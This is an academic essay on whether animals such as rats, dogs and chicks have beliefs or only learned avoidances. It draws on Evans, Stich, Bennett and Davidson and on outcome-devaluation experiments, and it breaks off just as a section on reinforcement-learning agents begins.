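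Evans reached much the same conclusion about tacit knowledge of meaning, which he described as insulated from the rest of a speaker's thoughts. Waights Hickman's *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding* argues instead that speakers have rationally accessible knowledge of the principles of meaning. If that is right, speakers are much less like the rat than Evans supposed. But this disagreement is about what speakers can use their knowledge for, and it does not challenge the requirement that beliefs be available to reasoning.

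For Evans, acting on a belief and drawing inferences from it test the same ability. He thinks of planning as a kind of inference, in which a person reasons from her beliefs and aims to something she can do. He also holds that principles of inference are never specific to one subject. Someone who can reason from "this powder is poisonous" to "it would be dangerous in the soup" can reason in the same way about berries or mushrooms. Philosophers often call this general ability having the concept of poison. In Evans's view, a creature that could not entertain the thought that some other food was poisonous would not believe that this one was. So the wide range of behaviour matters to him as a sign that the creature has such concepts and can reason with them.

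Stich's requirement is harder to apply to the rat than to Hess's subjects. The state that registered pupil size was isolated from the many ordinary beliefs the men plainly had. If all the rat's states are as narrow as its bait-shyness, the rat has no ordinary beliefs from which the bait-shyness could be isolated. To show that the rat could have the belief about the food, an experimenter would also have to find other beliefs that could combine with that belief.

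Stich's second mark of belief is access to consciousness. Normal, cooperative adults can usually report what they believe when asked. Stich admits that the photographs are a difficult case for this mark, because some of the subjects might have noticed the pupils if Hess had drawn their attention to them. He suggests that they would then have formed a new belief, and relies on inferential isolation to explain why their earlier state was not a belief. Inference is the more useful mark for a rat, which cannot report anything.

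Not everyone accepts that narrow states fall short of belief. Gilbert Harman thought that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina. Since he also held that inference relates beliefs to one another, he saw some reason to call even retinal stimulations beliefs. Stich accepts that inference may occur at these lower levels but gives up the assumption that only beliefs take part in it. He also asks what a person whose retina is stimulated is supposed to believe. She may know nothing about retinas, so she does not believe that hers is being stimulated in a certain way, and Harman conceded that the content might be impossible to put into words.

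Stich offers another way to describe such states. On his account, a state represents that something is so if it resembles the corresponding belief in some interesting way, for example in its usual causes or effects. How close the resemblance must be depends on the purpose of the description. Given how the rat's state arose and what it leads the rat to do, a psychologist could say that the state represents the food as poisonous without calling it a belief.

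Even if the remaining dispute is only about the word "belief", the choice of word can matter. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, called the question in his title moot because he thought it concerns how the concept of belief applies and not what animals are like. But in his earlier dispute with Harman, he had argued that if two groups of states work differently, calling both of them beliefs does not remove the difference, and psychologists will need a new word for the group that people ordinarily call beliefs. The rat's avoidance and the person's belief would be such a case if, as Evans suspected, they depend on different mechanisms.

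## How wide must the range be, and must it include language?

Evans required that a belief be able to show itself in many ways, but he did not say how many, and he focused on what the believer does. Jonathan Bennett thought the circumstances in which an animal acts matter at least as much. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, he imagines a water animal that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical (Bennett 1990). The movement may well bring it food. But the chemical is present every time, and we can describe the movement without mentioning food, so we have no reason to say that the animal thinks it is about to eat.

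Bennett's rule is roughly that we should explain an animal's behaviour by a belief only if we need the content of that belief to say what the occasions of the behaviour have in common. If a rat shuns a food only when it detects a particular smell, those occasions share the smell. Suppose instead that the rat shunned some foods because of their smell, others after seeing another rat fall ill from them, and others after finding a dead rat beside the dish. If the simplest thing these occasions shared was that each gave the rat evidence that the food was harmful, we would have grounds for saying the rat believed it was harmful.

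### Varied evidence and a single call

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, considers an animal that calls whenever it sees a black patch near the middle of a clear sky. It may simply respond to black patches, or it may think that a predator is near and want to warn its group. To find out, we vary the circumstances. Suppose the animal also calls in response to dozens of other stimuli. These might be unrelated triggers, or they might have a hidden stimulus in common, such as a faint smell that was there every time. But if all they share is that each is evidence of a predator, Bennett thinks we may say that the animal believes there is one. Evidence can be misleading, so an animal that calls at a toy kite may still believe that a predator is near.

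This animal makes the same call every time. Bennett accepts that, modifying his earlier view in response to a criticism by Christopher Peacocke. He thinks the reverse case is impossible. If exactly the same stimulus led an animal to run on one occasion and dig on another, and each time this was the right way to get food, its success would be magic, because it could not have worked out which to do from anything it perceived.

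Bennett and Evans therefore disagree about an animal that recognises a danger by many signs but has only one response to it. A burglar alarm may seem to favour Evans. The signals from its door, window and floor sensors may have nothing in common except that each is evidence of a burglar, yet adding more sensors would not make it a believer. But Bennett also holds that a belief about a predator explains a call only together with a desire for the others' safety and a belief that calling will keep them safe, and the alarm has no such desire. This answer is fair, but it still depends on varied behaviour, because we have little reason to think that an animal wants its companions to be safe if it never does anything for them except call.

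### The Quark

Bennett requires varied uses of information in one special case, when an animal wants to make others believe something. An animal that calls may want its companions to think that a predator is near, or it may only want them under a bush. If they always crawl under a bush when it calls, nothing in its behaviour favours the more complicated explanation, that it wants them to think a predator is near.

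Suppose the caller's companions run, search, freeze, climb or dig, depending on their situation. We could say that the caller wants them to run in one situation, climb in another, and so on through a long list. Bennett finds it more plausible that the caller wants them to do whatever suits the fact that a predator is near, which comes close to wanting them to believe it. But he then notices that all these actions have the same result, which is that nobody gets eaten. The caller may have learned only that calling when a predator is near keeps anyone from being eaten, and it may have no thought about what its companions believe.

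To avoid this problem, Bennett invents an object called a Quark, which the animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. The information that a Quark is nearby helps a hungry animal in one way and a cold one in another, and these uses have no single result in common. If an animal called whenever its companions could use this information in any of these ways, we would have evidence that it wanted them to have it. Bennett says that without such variety he can find no justification for attributing a desire to produce a belief, and he concedes that perhaps no nonhuman animal meets this condition.

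Although Bennett limits the requirement to this case, the Quark also helps clarify Evans's criterion. A rat may avoid a food by several different movements, but the result each time is that it doesn't eat the food. For a person, poison is more like a Quark. The width of the range depends on how many different aims the information can serve, and many different movements may all serve the same aim.

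### Ants, plovers and monkeys

Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, build a similar idea into their account of belief in general. They borrow Kim Sterelny's notion of a decoupled representation, stored information that is not tied to one particular response. They hold that beliefs are decoupled representations that can combine with other information and with a variety of motives.

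Some ants carry dead members of the colony out of the nest. The smell of oleic acid triggers this behaviour, and once an ant has registered the smell, its next actions are more or less predictable. The ant adjusts its steps to the ground, but Starzak and Newen regard these adjustments as triggered responses too. They conclude that the ant has no belief that its nestmate is dead.

Ruth Millikan (1995) offers a way to describe the ant's state. She compares two uses of a grocery list. A shopping list is "directive", because if the bag doesn't match it, the shopper should change what is in the bag. An inventory of the bag is "descriptive", because if the two don't match, she should correct the list. Millikan proposes that some representations are both at once, and calls them pushmi-pullyu representations after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The ant's state would amount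 to something like "corpse here, take it out". If a rat's state amounted to "poison here, keep away", and the rat couldn't separate the two halves, it could not use the information about the poison to get rid of a rival.

Learning alone doesn't distinguish beliefs from pushmi-pullyu representations. When a predator on foot comes near its nest, the piping plover, a small shore bird, pretends to have a broken wing. The predator follows what looks like an easy meal, and the plover flies off once they are far enough from the nest. Plovers treat people as possible predators, but they can learn that particular people are harmless if they have come close without attacking. But when a plover classes someone near its nest as a predator, its only response is the broken-wing display. Starzak and Newen conclude that learning has changed what triggers the display, but that the plover's representation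 of predators is still a pushmi-pullyu one.

Bennett's rule might lead to a different verdict on the plover. A person's appearance, approach and past conduct all affect whether the bird puts on its display, and perhaps the simplest thing these occasions have in common is that each gives the bird evidence of a threat to its nest. If so, the plover meets Bennett's requirement for inputs but not Starzak and Newen's requirement for new uses. Starzak and Newen's requirement seems the better guide here, because an elaborate way of recognising predators could serve a reflex that always produces the same response as well as it could serve a belief.

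Vervet monkeys show that one animal may have both kinds of state. According to Starzak and Newen, vervets flee eagles, snakes and leopards in different ways, and their representations of these predators are tightly coupled to those responses. But vervets can use what they know about social relations in many actions. It would therefore be a mistake to ask only whether vervets have beliefs, since the answer may be different for predators than for social relations.

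The contrast with pushmi-pullyu states is open to challenge. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that if simple representations are of this kind, then on theories like Millikan's, which base content on biological function, all representations must be. The label would then not distinguish an ant's representations from a person's. But Starzak and Newen could drop the label and still distinguish a state that can drive only one routine from one that can combine with many others. Ward (2026) would go further and use decoupling to decide what counts as a directive state, meaning a representation of what to do. On that view, a directive state must contribute to an outcome in a way that can be separated from any particular behaviour, so a state that can only set off one fixed routine would not qualify.

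### Degrees of decoupling

A state can also be decoupled in one respect and not in another. An animal may remember something for hours before acting on it, but still be able to use the memory for only one kind of activity. Starzak and Newen call such states "belief-like", and think a state is more belief-like the more freely it combines with other information and motives. Peter Carruthers, by contrast, thinks that beliefs must be fully decoupled from motives, and he explains differences in flexibility between species by differences in working memory. Starzak and Newen find it more plausible that decoupling evolved gradually. They add that complete decoupling may be a misleading ideal even for people, whose beliefs also come with typical tendencies to act.

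Before we credit an animal with a particular belief, Starzak and Newen set three conditions:

1. The animal's behaviour must be complex enough, in the sense that it can use what it has learned in different and new ways.
2. The internal states behind this behaviour must be largely informational, and they must combine with one another.
3. The animal must be sensitive to new information, able to sort it into categories, and able to adjust its stored information when the evidence changes.

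They expect such states to have parts that an animal can recombine. The parrot Alex, whom Irene Pepperberg trained, could classify one object as red, as round and as wooden, and apply the same categories to other objects. An animal that can do this can represent one thing as having several properties and one property as belonging to several things.

Starzak and Newen also apply the conditions to rats in a maze with eight arms. The rats can learn that if they find ordinary food in one arm in the morning, there will be chocolate in another at midday. Starzak and Newen credit them with believing this, because the rats combine information about the kind of food, the place and the time, and can reorganise it when the arrangement changes. The example is good evidence that the rats can combine pieces of information, but much weaker evidence that they could use the same information when they had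 other motives, because in Starzak and Newen's description they always use it to get food. A person who knew where the chocolate was could also hide it, or steer a rival to the wrong arm.

### Davidson's case for language

None of the three conditions mentions language. Davidson thought leaving it out was a fundamental mistake, and gave several arguments for denying beliefs to creatures that cannot speak. One starts from a story by Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and rears up against the oak. Malcolm thought the story showed that dogs think. Davidson asked exactly which thought the dog was supposed to have. The oak may also be the oldest tree in the garden, and a person can believe the cat is in the oak without believing it is in the oldest tree. Nothing the dog does seems to favour one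 description over the other. The rat raises the same problem. Its food may be poisonous, may contain arsenic, and may be what the experimenter mixed on Tuesday, and a person could believe any one of these without believing the others.

Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, points out a gap in this reasoning. Even if beliefs and sentences both have definite contents, it doesn't follow that only a creature with language can have beliefs, unless nothing except language has definite content. She also doubts that all human beliefs are so definite. And if Jerry Fodor is right that thinking takes place in an inner language, a creature might have all the precision it needs without being able to speak.

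Davidson's main argument, as Roskies reconstructs it, is that a creature needs beliefs to have any propositional attitude, needs the concept of belief to have beliefs, and needs a language to have that concept. This argument doesn't depend on precision. Davidson connected the concept of belief with the idea of objective truth. Someone who grasps this idea understands that the world may not be as she takes it to be. Davidson thought we acquire it by communicating with others about a world we share.

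Roskies replies that the argument fails whether we take the concept of belief to be demanding or modest. Psychologists often test for the demanding concept by asking whether a child understands that someone else has a false belief. Many of them think children pass only at about four, yet children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". It is hard to deny that these children have beliefs, so having beliefs does not require the demanding concept. Some newer studies suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If those studies are right, even the demanding concept does not require language.

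The modest version requires only a grasp of the difference between how things are and how they seem. Davidson took surprise as a sign of this grasp, because a person who is surprised recognises that she was wrong. Roskies cites experiments in which infants too young to speak look longer at events that violate their expectations, and concludes that surprise doesn't need language. One could object that looking longer shows only that something didn't match, and that the infant may not think that it was wrong. But if Davidson required that thought, he would need another argument to show that every believer must be capable of it. A rat might expect a food to be harmless, fall ill and stop expecting that, without reflecting on its mistake.

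### Fido's bone

Stich's 1979 argument is harder to answer, because he doesn't claim that believers must think about beliefs. A dog, Fido, watches his master bury a meaty bone and then digs there. Stich denies that Fido believes there is a meaty bone in the yard, because Fido has no idea where bones come from or what they do in a body. He wouldn't care about the bones of the middle ear, and he would happily chew a plastic bone with the right flavour. Nobody could explain the difference to him. We would not say that a person with such incurable ignorance had beliefs about bones, so we should not say it of Fido.

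David Armstrong had suggested that psychologists might one day discover what the dog's concepts are. Stich imagines that they succeed and compile a complete list of the shapes, textures and molecules that lead Fido to treat something as a bone. They still could not say that Fido believes there is an object with those properties in front of him, because only someone who knew geometry and organic chemistry could believe that. Stich thinks we can state the content of someone's belief only if that person's other beliefs on the subject are largely like our own. Davidson had required most of the surrounding beliefs to be true, and held that too much error "blurs the focus" of a belief. Stich instead requires them to agree with ours, and we have the same trouble stating what a creature believes whether it has too few of our beliefs or many false ones.

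Stich leaves open whether Fido has beliefs. Fido may have states that, like beliefs, arise from perception, lead to one another and combine with desires, but that have no content we can express. Stich allows that an artefact might have such states too. If we call them beliefs, we have no obvious way to say when they are true. If we refuse, whether a state is a belief depends on how much its owner resembles us, and a future scientist whose theories were radically unlike ours would have no beliefs when she taught them. Stich, who ends with his young son's answer about animals ("A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."), thinks our ordinary concept of belief cannot decide the matter.

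### Rough descriptions of beliefs

Starzak and Newen reply that Stich demands more precision than people need when they describe one another's beliefs. In an example they borrow from Eric Schwitzgebel, a boy called Davy comes home from his first day at school in tears, and his mother says he thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict. Her remark explains why he is crying, even if he doesn't know his teacher's name.

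The example doesn't quite answer Stich's objection. Davy's mother has used a name in place of however Davy thinks of his teacher, but she has kept his idea that the teacher is too strict. With Fido and the rat, the problem words are "bone" and "poisonous", which describe what they take a thing to be. Stich had already pointed out that we can't swap such words freely in ordinary English. Suppose that the people who will audit Jones's class happen to be exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. Jones may believe that his head of department will audit the class, but it does not follow that he believes she has seen a panda born.

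Starzak and Newen have a better reply, which is that people's beliefs also differ from one another. No two people have the same beliefs about poison, and a toxicologist and a child mean somewhat different things by the word. If the content of a belief depended on all of a person's other beliefs, and a description had to match it exactly, nobody could describe anybody else's beliefs. Starzak and Newen mention a three-year-old who believes that Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow. She can't define "uncle", but the belief explains why she is painting him a picture. Before his last visit, she made him a special drink. We interpret the description in light of what three-year-olds can do, and Starzak and Newen propose that we interpret descriptions of animals' beliefs in the same way.

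This seems right, provided that an approximate description can turn out to be a bad one. "The food is poisonous" and "eating this makes me ill" are both rough descriptions of what a rat might believe, but they lead us to expect different behaviour. Only the first would give a mother rat a reason to keep her pups from the food. We can prefer whichever description fits what the rat goes on to do, even if neither is exact. This is much easier with a speaker, because we can ask her whether she means that the food would harm others. But Roskies rightly warns against confusing the best evidence for a condition with the only evidence. A rash is evidence of Lyme disease, although some people with the disease never get one and many rashes have other causes.

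### Where habit ends

If language is not necessary and decoupling comes in degrees, even very simple animals may qualify as believers to some extent. Starzak and Newen accept that it would be big news to discover that frogs have beliefs, and that philosophers shouldn't get this result by redefining the word. They therefore treat flexibility as a measure of how belief-like a state is, and deny that there must be a sharp line. But they also say that we can adequately describe the honeybee's waggle dance in terms of belief, because bees learn how the sun moves locally and store the direction of a food source for many minutes before they dance. If bees have beliefs in this sense, saying that an animal has beliefs tells us very little unless we also say how far it can put its information to new uses.

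A graded criterion can still separate belief from habit, but only if we are careful about what we count. Someone could train a vervet to make a fourth kind of escape from a fourth kind of predator. It would then have a wider repertoire, but its information about leopards would be no more available for other purposes than before. The same goes for a rat that learns ten ways of getting away from a food, each through its own course of punishment. What counts, as with the mother rat and her pups, is whether an animal with a new aim or a new piece of information does something new and fitting without further training. (Bennett was unsure whether it would matter if thousands of separate mechanisms lay behind such behaviour.)

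An animal either does this on a given occasion or doesn't, but how many subjects and aims it can do it with is a matter of degree. A rat might use what it knows about a maze's layout to find food, reach water or escape, taking routes it had never practised, yet use its experience of a poisoned food only to avoid that food. Such a rat would have beliefs about places, but its avoidance of the food would be a habit.

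## Which experiments can tell a belief from a learned avoidance?

Outcome devaluation is the best-known test of whether an animal adjusts its behaviour to a new aim without further training. After the animal has learned to work for a reward, the experimenter makes the reward unattractive. Experimenters often do this by making the animal ill after it has eaten the reward, so the test starts by giving a rat the kind of aversion that Evans discussed.

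### The lever and the pellets

According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the first report of the effect came from Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. The experiment had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They also received another food, which came whether or not they pressed.
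2. One group acquired an aversion to the pellets, because the experimenters let the rats eat them and then injected lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. A control group acquired an aversion to the other food.
3. Both groups could press the lever again, but no pellets came.

The rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than the controls, whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session.

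The control rats had an aversion too, so a general effect of illness, such as sluggishness, can't explain the difference. In a later test in which the rats could earn food again, Adams and Dickinson confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed in which food they disliked, and this would affect pressing only if the rats had connected the lever with the pellets.

The last stage is informative because no pellets came. If the lever had still delivered them, a rat that knew nothing about what the lever did could have pressed out of habit, found a disgusting pellet, and pressed less afterwards, as it would after any punishment. Without pellets, pressing teaches both groups the same thing, which is that it no longer pays. Both may slow down, but this new learning gives neither a reason to slow down more than the other. The difference must come from what the rats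 learned earlier: first that pressing brings this food, and then, in a stage where pressing played no part, that the food is unpleasant. A rat that had stored only how well pressing had paid would have had no reason to press less. (Computer scientists would call this model-free learning, as opposed to model-based learning, which stores what each action leads to.)

Balleine and colleagues ran one test with the reward and one without, and their results show how misleading a test with the reward can be. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order, either pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, or the reverse. In a single session they earned a sugar solution by doing this, performing each action about six times a minute. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar.

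The next day, with no sugar available, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats that had fallen ill performed the second action less from the start. When the sugar returned in a later session, those rats soon cut back on both actions. Someone who ran only the session with sugar might have concluded that both actions had depended all along on how much the rats wanted sugar.

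### Two criteria

In 1990 Dickinson and Cecilia Heyes proposed a general rule for explaining what animals do, which Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate and defend. On their view, we should explain an action by belief and desire only if there is experimental evidence that it results from a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that result. This gives two criteria:

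- The action must depend on the animal's knowledge of what it causes.
- The action must depend on the present value of that outcome to the animal.

Hurley's *Making sense of animals* uses an example with rats to explain why meeting the second criterion is not enough. The rats approach the place where food normally arrives, but they approach less if the food becomes associated with nausea, so their approach depends on how much they value the food. Yet they go on approaching under an "omission schedule", in which approaching the place cancels the food. In this respect, their approach resembles salivation. An animal salivates where it expects food, but not in order to get it, and will continue even if salivating makes the food disappear.

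An experimenter therefore needs to vary both what the action causes and how much the animal wants the result. The table shows what a rat should do if the two criteria hold. In the second row, pellets arrive unless the rat presses.

| | The rat likes the pellets | The rat loathes the pellets |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing brings pellets | Press | Don't press |
| Pressing prevents pellets | Don't press | Press, if they are worth preventing |

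A rat that loathes the pellets should press less in the first row and more in the second. If the lever had only become less attractive, the rat would press less in both rows. Adams and Dickinson's experiment covers only the first row.

### Chicks that chase their food away

*An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) describes the best-known example of an action that seems to fail the first criterion. Hershberger tested forty hungry chicks, from a few days old, in a narrow alley with a food cup from which they had learned to eat. Photocells tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For twenty chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they reached it by walking further than usual.

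For the other twenty chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. A chick that took a one-centimetre step towards the cup ended up a centimetre further from it. To reach a cup 7.6 centimetres away, the chick had to walk 7.6 centimetres in the opposite direction, while the cup travelled 15.2 centimetres and caught up.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial. In each condition, the cup moved alone for half the chicks, and for the other half everything they could see moved with it.

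| How far the cup moved | What moved | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Half as far as the chick | Cup alone | 99% |
| Half as far as the chick | Everything visible | 94% |
| Twice as far as the chick | Cup alone | 35% |
| Twice as far as the chick | Everything visible | 22% |

On the last day Hershberger also gave the chicks ten trials with the motor switched off. The two groups that had done badly, mostly chasing the cup as it receded, reached it on 100 and 97 per cent of these trials, so they could walk to food and wanted it.

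Hershberger was testing the theory that animals control what they perceive by correcting errors, much as a thermostat does. A thermostat with its wiring reversed heats a room that is already too hot, which makes the error larger. Similarly, a chick that normally reduces its distance from food by walking towards it will keep chasing the food and fall further behind if walking towards it increases the distance. Heyes and Dickinson argued that if the chicks had approached because they believed that approaching would get them food, a hundred trials should have given them ample reason to change their minds.

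### Could the chicks still have believed it?

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected in 1995 that the chicks sometimes got the food. A success rate of around 30 per cent might be enough to sustain the belief that approaching works. People keep fishing in places where they catch something less often than that, and a chick that had never discovered that walking away works better would have no other method to compare approaching with.

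Heyes and Dickinson replied with evidence from a pigeon. A small light regularly came on before food, and the pigeon started to peck at it, as pigeons do. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked the light. At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got nothing. The light no longer signalled food, so the pecking died away. But once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the light again, and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in forty trials, and such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

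The pigeon had therefore experienced the better method, which was to get food by not pecking. If it had been pecking because it believed that pecking produced food, this experience should have weakened the belief. Instead, getting food this way brought the pecking back. This is much easier to explain if the pigeon pecks at whatever signals food than if it pecks in order to get food.

The reply works for the pigeon, but it is less conclusive for the chicks. Their low success rate doesn't show that they went through the same cycle, and they may never have walked away for long enough to learn what walking away did. Even a chick that had learned this might have kept running towards the cup. Similarly, a person trimming her fringe in a mirror may keep moving the scissors the wrong way even though she knows how mirrors work, because that knowledge isn't controlling her hand. Failing the first criterion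 therefore counts against explaining the action by a belief about its effects, but it doesn't show that the animal lacks that belief.

Allen and Bekoff also thought that no single experiment could settle the question, because anyone defending a belief attribution can change the background assumptions. Heyes and Dickinson accepted this but added that there must be some evidence that would lead us to give up an explanation by belief, because people are tempted to use beliefs to explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light. Evolution makes the temptation harder to resist, because walking towards food in nature almost always brings it closer, so a chick with no idea what walking achieves will look as sensible as one that knows. The difference appears only in unnatural situations such as Hershberger's alley.

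Allen and Bekoff also worried that a belief may affect behaviour without the animal reasoning from it to a suitable action. For example, a bee's "cognitive map" of its surroundings might have content even if the bee failed both criteria. Heyes and Dickinson agreed that beliefs can have such effects but asked how anyone would distinguish them from the effects of states that are not about anything. If a predator's "search image" of its prey never controls behaviour that makes sense given its content, an observer has little reason to think that the image has that content for the predator.

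Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, opposes fixing a definition before doing the experiments. Early chemists identified gold by its colour, density and hardness, but defining gold by those properties would have been premature, because it might have turned out to occur in more than one form, as carbon does. He also recommends looking for independent signs of a belief. For example, a man who believes it will rain may warn his friends as well as carry an umbrella. This seems the right way to treat the two criteria. Meeting both is good evidence that an animal has a belief about what its action causes, and failing one is a reason to look for other signs before deciding.

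### Why a rat may need to taste the food again

Heyes and Dickinson described how easily an experimenter can reach a false negative. Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained hungry rats to work for food, and then made them thirsty. A thirsty rat has more use for a sugar solution than for dry pellets, so one would expect thirst to affect what it works for. It did so only if the rat had previously consumed both while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might have concluded that the rats' actions had nothing to do with what they wanted.

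Balleine and colleagues call what these rats needed "incentive learning", which means learning from direct experience how much something is worth to them in their new condition. Rats can also need it after an illness. In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson compared two explanations of how falling ill after drinking sugar solution makes a rat less willing to work for it. In the first, the sugar becomes a signal that illness is coming, and the rat should press the lever less as soon as it has learned this. In the second, the illness creates a hidden association that has no effect on pressing until the rat tastes the sugar again and finds it unpleasant.

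Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sugar in a single session, then gave them an injection that made them ill. When the rats were later tested without sugar, only those that had tasted sugar again since the illness pressed less. This fits the second explanation. It is also consistent with the original experiment, because Adams and Dickinson paired the pellets with illness several times, and a rat that ate pellets at the second pairing was tasting them again after the first illness.

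The explanation that failed is the one that comes closer to a belief about poison. A person who believed that a drink would make her ill wouldn't need another sip to decide that it wasn't worth working for. The rats did need one, which suggests that their reluctance to press came from finding the sugar disgusting, and that no belief about its effects was controlling the lever. (They might still have had such a belief and failed to use it, like the man who didn't think of using the poison.)

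Dickinson has described a similar experience of his own. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the stalls, and he gagged when he put some watermelon in his mouth. He had walked there because he knew how to get watermelon and still valued it as he had the day before. His gagging was a learned avoidance, which could have continued even if he was certain that the wine had made him sick.

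Rats do not always need to taste a food again before illness makes them work less for it. In 1992 and 1994 Robert Rescorla reported experiments in which hungry rats pressed a lever for one reward and pulled a chain for another. After one reward was paired with illness once, the rats performed the action for it less often, although they had not tasted it since. Balleine and colleagues suggest that this depends on how close the action is to the food. In the Cambridge apparatus, a rat had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the food. Illness reduced panel-pushing at once but reduced lever-pressing only after the rat had tasted the food again. Rescorla's rats had no panel to push, so fewer steps separated pressing the lever or pulling the chain from eating.

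The two-action experiment supports this suggestion. In the first version, the rats that fell ill immediately after the sugar performed the second action, the one just before the sugar, less often, but not the first. Balleine and colleagues then ran a second version in which every rat fell ill immediately after earning sugar. Before the test, half of them tasted the sugar again and half drank water. Tasting the sugar reduced the first action and made no difference to the second. The researchers attribute the effect on the second action to the same kind of conditioning that makes an animal salivate when food is near.

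A rat's refusal to perform an action close to the food is therefore poor evidence of belief, because it may come from something like the nausea Dickinson felt in front of the stalls. Actions further from the food, such as pressing a lever, are better evidence. They show that the rat has stored the fact that pressing leads to sugar and, separately, a value for the sugar. Knowing this fact, the rat can change how much it presses when the value changes, without any new practice at the lever, although the stored value can be out of date.

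### When practice makes the outcome irrelevant

Training the rats for too long can also produce a false negative. *The Effects of Motivation on Extensively Trained Behavior* (Niv, Dayan and Joel) reviews experiments in which moderately trained rats pressed a lever less after the food was devalued, while extensively trained rats kept pressing at the usual rate, even if they had tasted the food again and had the chance to discover that they no longer liked it. The usual explanation is that rats first press to get the food, but with training, pressing becomes a habit triggered by the sight of the lever, whatever the food is worth to them.

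In their first experiment, Niv and colleagues trained thirteen hungry rats for fifteen sessions with a lever that delivered sugar solution. They then made seven of the rats thirsty and kept six hungry. The solution is useful to both hungry and thirsty rats, and the two groups drank similar amounts in a later test. But when the lever delivered nothing, the thirsty rats pressed it less than the hungry ones did. Niv and colleagues think this may be because the rats had learned to press in a situation that included feeling hungry, and thirst made the situation less familiar. This is a warning that a rat's behaviour can change with its needs even if the rat does not reason about what it wants.

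Long training does not always have this effect. Rats that learn two actions for two different rewards seem to resist forming habits. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity in an action sequence*, Delamater trained rats on a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days, and the two groups were equally sensitive to devaluation on an overall measure. An action that has become smooth and automatic may therefore still depend on what the animal wants.

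A habit is weak evidence that an animal has forgotten what its action does. A man who has moved house may absent-mindedly drive to his old address, but he will give the new one if a passenger asks where he lives. Rats may be similar. In some experiments, an unexpected meal just before the test made a well-practised action depend on its outcome again. The meal could hardly have taught the rats what the lever did, so they had presumably known it all along. If so, the same rat can have both the stored fact and the habit, and which of them controls its pressing can vary from day to day.

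### A disgusting taste becomes attractive

In the experiments so far, a rat's stored values have tended to lag behind its needs, but Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge found a case in which they do not. Their rats had never been short of salt. From time to time a small stick came out of the cage wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats hated this and came to avoid the stick, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall.

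Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong craving for salt. The next time the stick came out, without the salty water, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. They had never tasted salt while they needed it, and all their experiences of the stick had been unpleasant.

If the rats had stored only that the stick was bad, they would have kept avoiding it. Because they approached it once they needed salt, they must also have stored something about what came with it. Evans described a more limited state in his rat, one that could lead only to avoiding the food. An observer who watched the salt rats only before the injection would have seen them avoid the stick and might have concluded that their state was just as limited.

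However, the experiment bears only on the second criterion. Gnawing the stick doesn't produce salt, and the rats may have gnawed it for the same reason that the pigeon pecked the light. We would need to know whether they would stay away if approaching the stick prevented the salt from coming. The stick also appeared only seconds before the salt, which makes approaching it more like the last action in Balleine's sequence than the first. Finally, a lack of salt can kill, so rats may have inherited a tendency to seek it when they are short of it. This would explain why they didn't need to learn what salt was worth to them, but it wouldn't help them with most other things they might learn about.

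### How much of the range do the tests sample?

Devaluation changes how much a rat wants one outcome, and an omission schedule changes what one action causes. Even if a rat behaved as the table of likes and loathings requires, it would show only that it can combine one piece of information, about what pressing does, with two attitudes towards the same pellets. We still wouldn't know whether it could do what Evans's believer can, which is to use this information for a new purpose, such as feeding its young, and combine it with other information, such as that a rival is waiting by the food tray.

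Hurley thinks that an animal can act for its own reasons without having such general abilities. On her account, it must be able to pursue the same aim by different means, use the same means for different aims, and make mistakes. But it may have this flexibility only in certain contexts, which she calls "islands of practical rationality". A rat that met both criteria at the lever could have a reason of its own for pressing, even if it could do nothing else with what it knew. Hurley is concerned with reasons for action, so Evans could accept much of this and still deny that the rat has a belief. The tests are much better suited to finding Hurley's islands than the general concepts that Evans wanted.

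Devaluation experiments are better suited to finding beliefs about what a lever delivers than beliefs that a food is poisonous. Adams and Dickinson's result is good evidence that the rats knew which food the lever brought. But their aversion to the food may have been only disgust, which would be enough to reduce their pressing even if they had no belief that the food was poisonous.

To tell disgust from a belief that food is poisonous, an experimenter would have to give the rat a reason to want another animal to eat the food. Suppose a mother rat has learned that one lever sends pellets to her pups and another sends them to an aggressor, then falls ill after eating the pellets herself. If she merely finds them disgusting, she may press both levers less. If she believes they are poisonous to rats in general, and wants to protect her pups and be rid of the aggressor, she should press the pups'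 lever less and the aggressor's lever more. None of the experiments described here gave a rat that choice.

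## Does an artificial agent that learns to avoid a penalised action believe that it is harmful?

The programmer of a simple reinforcement-learning agent decides what it stores, so we can easily check what it has stored about an action, which nobody can do with a rat and a lever. We can therefore take agents that store different things but behave alike while a penalty is in force, and compare what they do when the task changes.

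### An agent that tends plants

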